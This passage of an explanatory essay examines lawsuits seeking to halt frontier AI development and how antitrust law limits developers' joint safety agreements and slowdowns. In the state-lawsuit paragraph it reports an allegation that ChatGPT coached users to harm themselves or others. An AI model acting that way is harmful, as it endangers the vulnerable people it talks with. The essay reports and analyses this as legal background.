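Some campaigners argue that existing law forbids what the developers are doing. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court order stopping development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the practices they call unlawful include building systems that improve themselves. They also accuse the companies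 of creating a public nuisance.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes from AI. Such statements help show that the companies knew of a danger, but not that developing the technology breaks a law, which is the harder part of the case.

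The California statute also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court made this requirement easier for advocacy groups to meet in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice. Even then, a judge might decline to set national AI policy through an injunction. No court had ruled on the claims by the day after the filing, when Bot Mutiny reported on the suit.

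State governments may have better prospects, because they sue as law enforcers. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Those states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, but the pause suggests that a lawsuit can influence a developer before any judge rules.

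A court order against further development wouldn't necessarily take away the model a bank already uses, but it could stop the developer from improving that model's safeguards if the judge didn't distinguish a safety update from a more capable version.

### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Developers could close some gaps together without waiting for Congress, but US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers who warn each other about a new way to bypass safeguards are unlikely to break this law. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers lose a choice that competition would have given them and can sue for three times their losses.

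Such a delay may be unlawful even if it is well intended. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would struggle to distinguish a general slowdown from that case, but a narrow agreement to withhold a proven attack method should be easier to defend.

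The issue became more pressing in October, when Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. Publicly supporting a slowdown is not an agreement to slow down. US law also protects companies that jointly lobby the government for a law slowing them all, even if that law would reduce competition.

A more practical test is the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding to keep their models from helping to break cryptography. If the two companies agreed on those safeguards, a customer could call the agreement a pact to withhold a feature. The companies would have a good answer, because the restriction is narrow and they consulted the government closely about what to disclose. But informal official approval is not a complete defence, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it lawful.

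The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could go further with an antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about defined hazards, such as methods of attack, if they keep records for regulators. A wider exemption that let them agree on release dates would be riskier, because they could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep out a new competitor. If a delay is necessary for safety, it would be better for a public authority to order it under a statute, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of agreeing among themselves.
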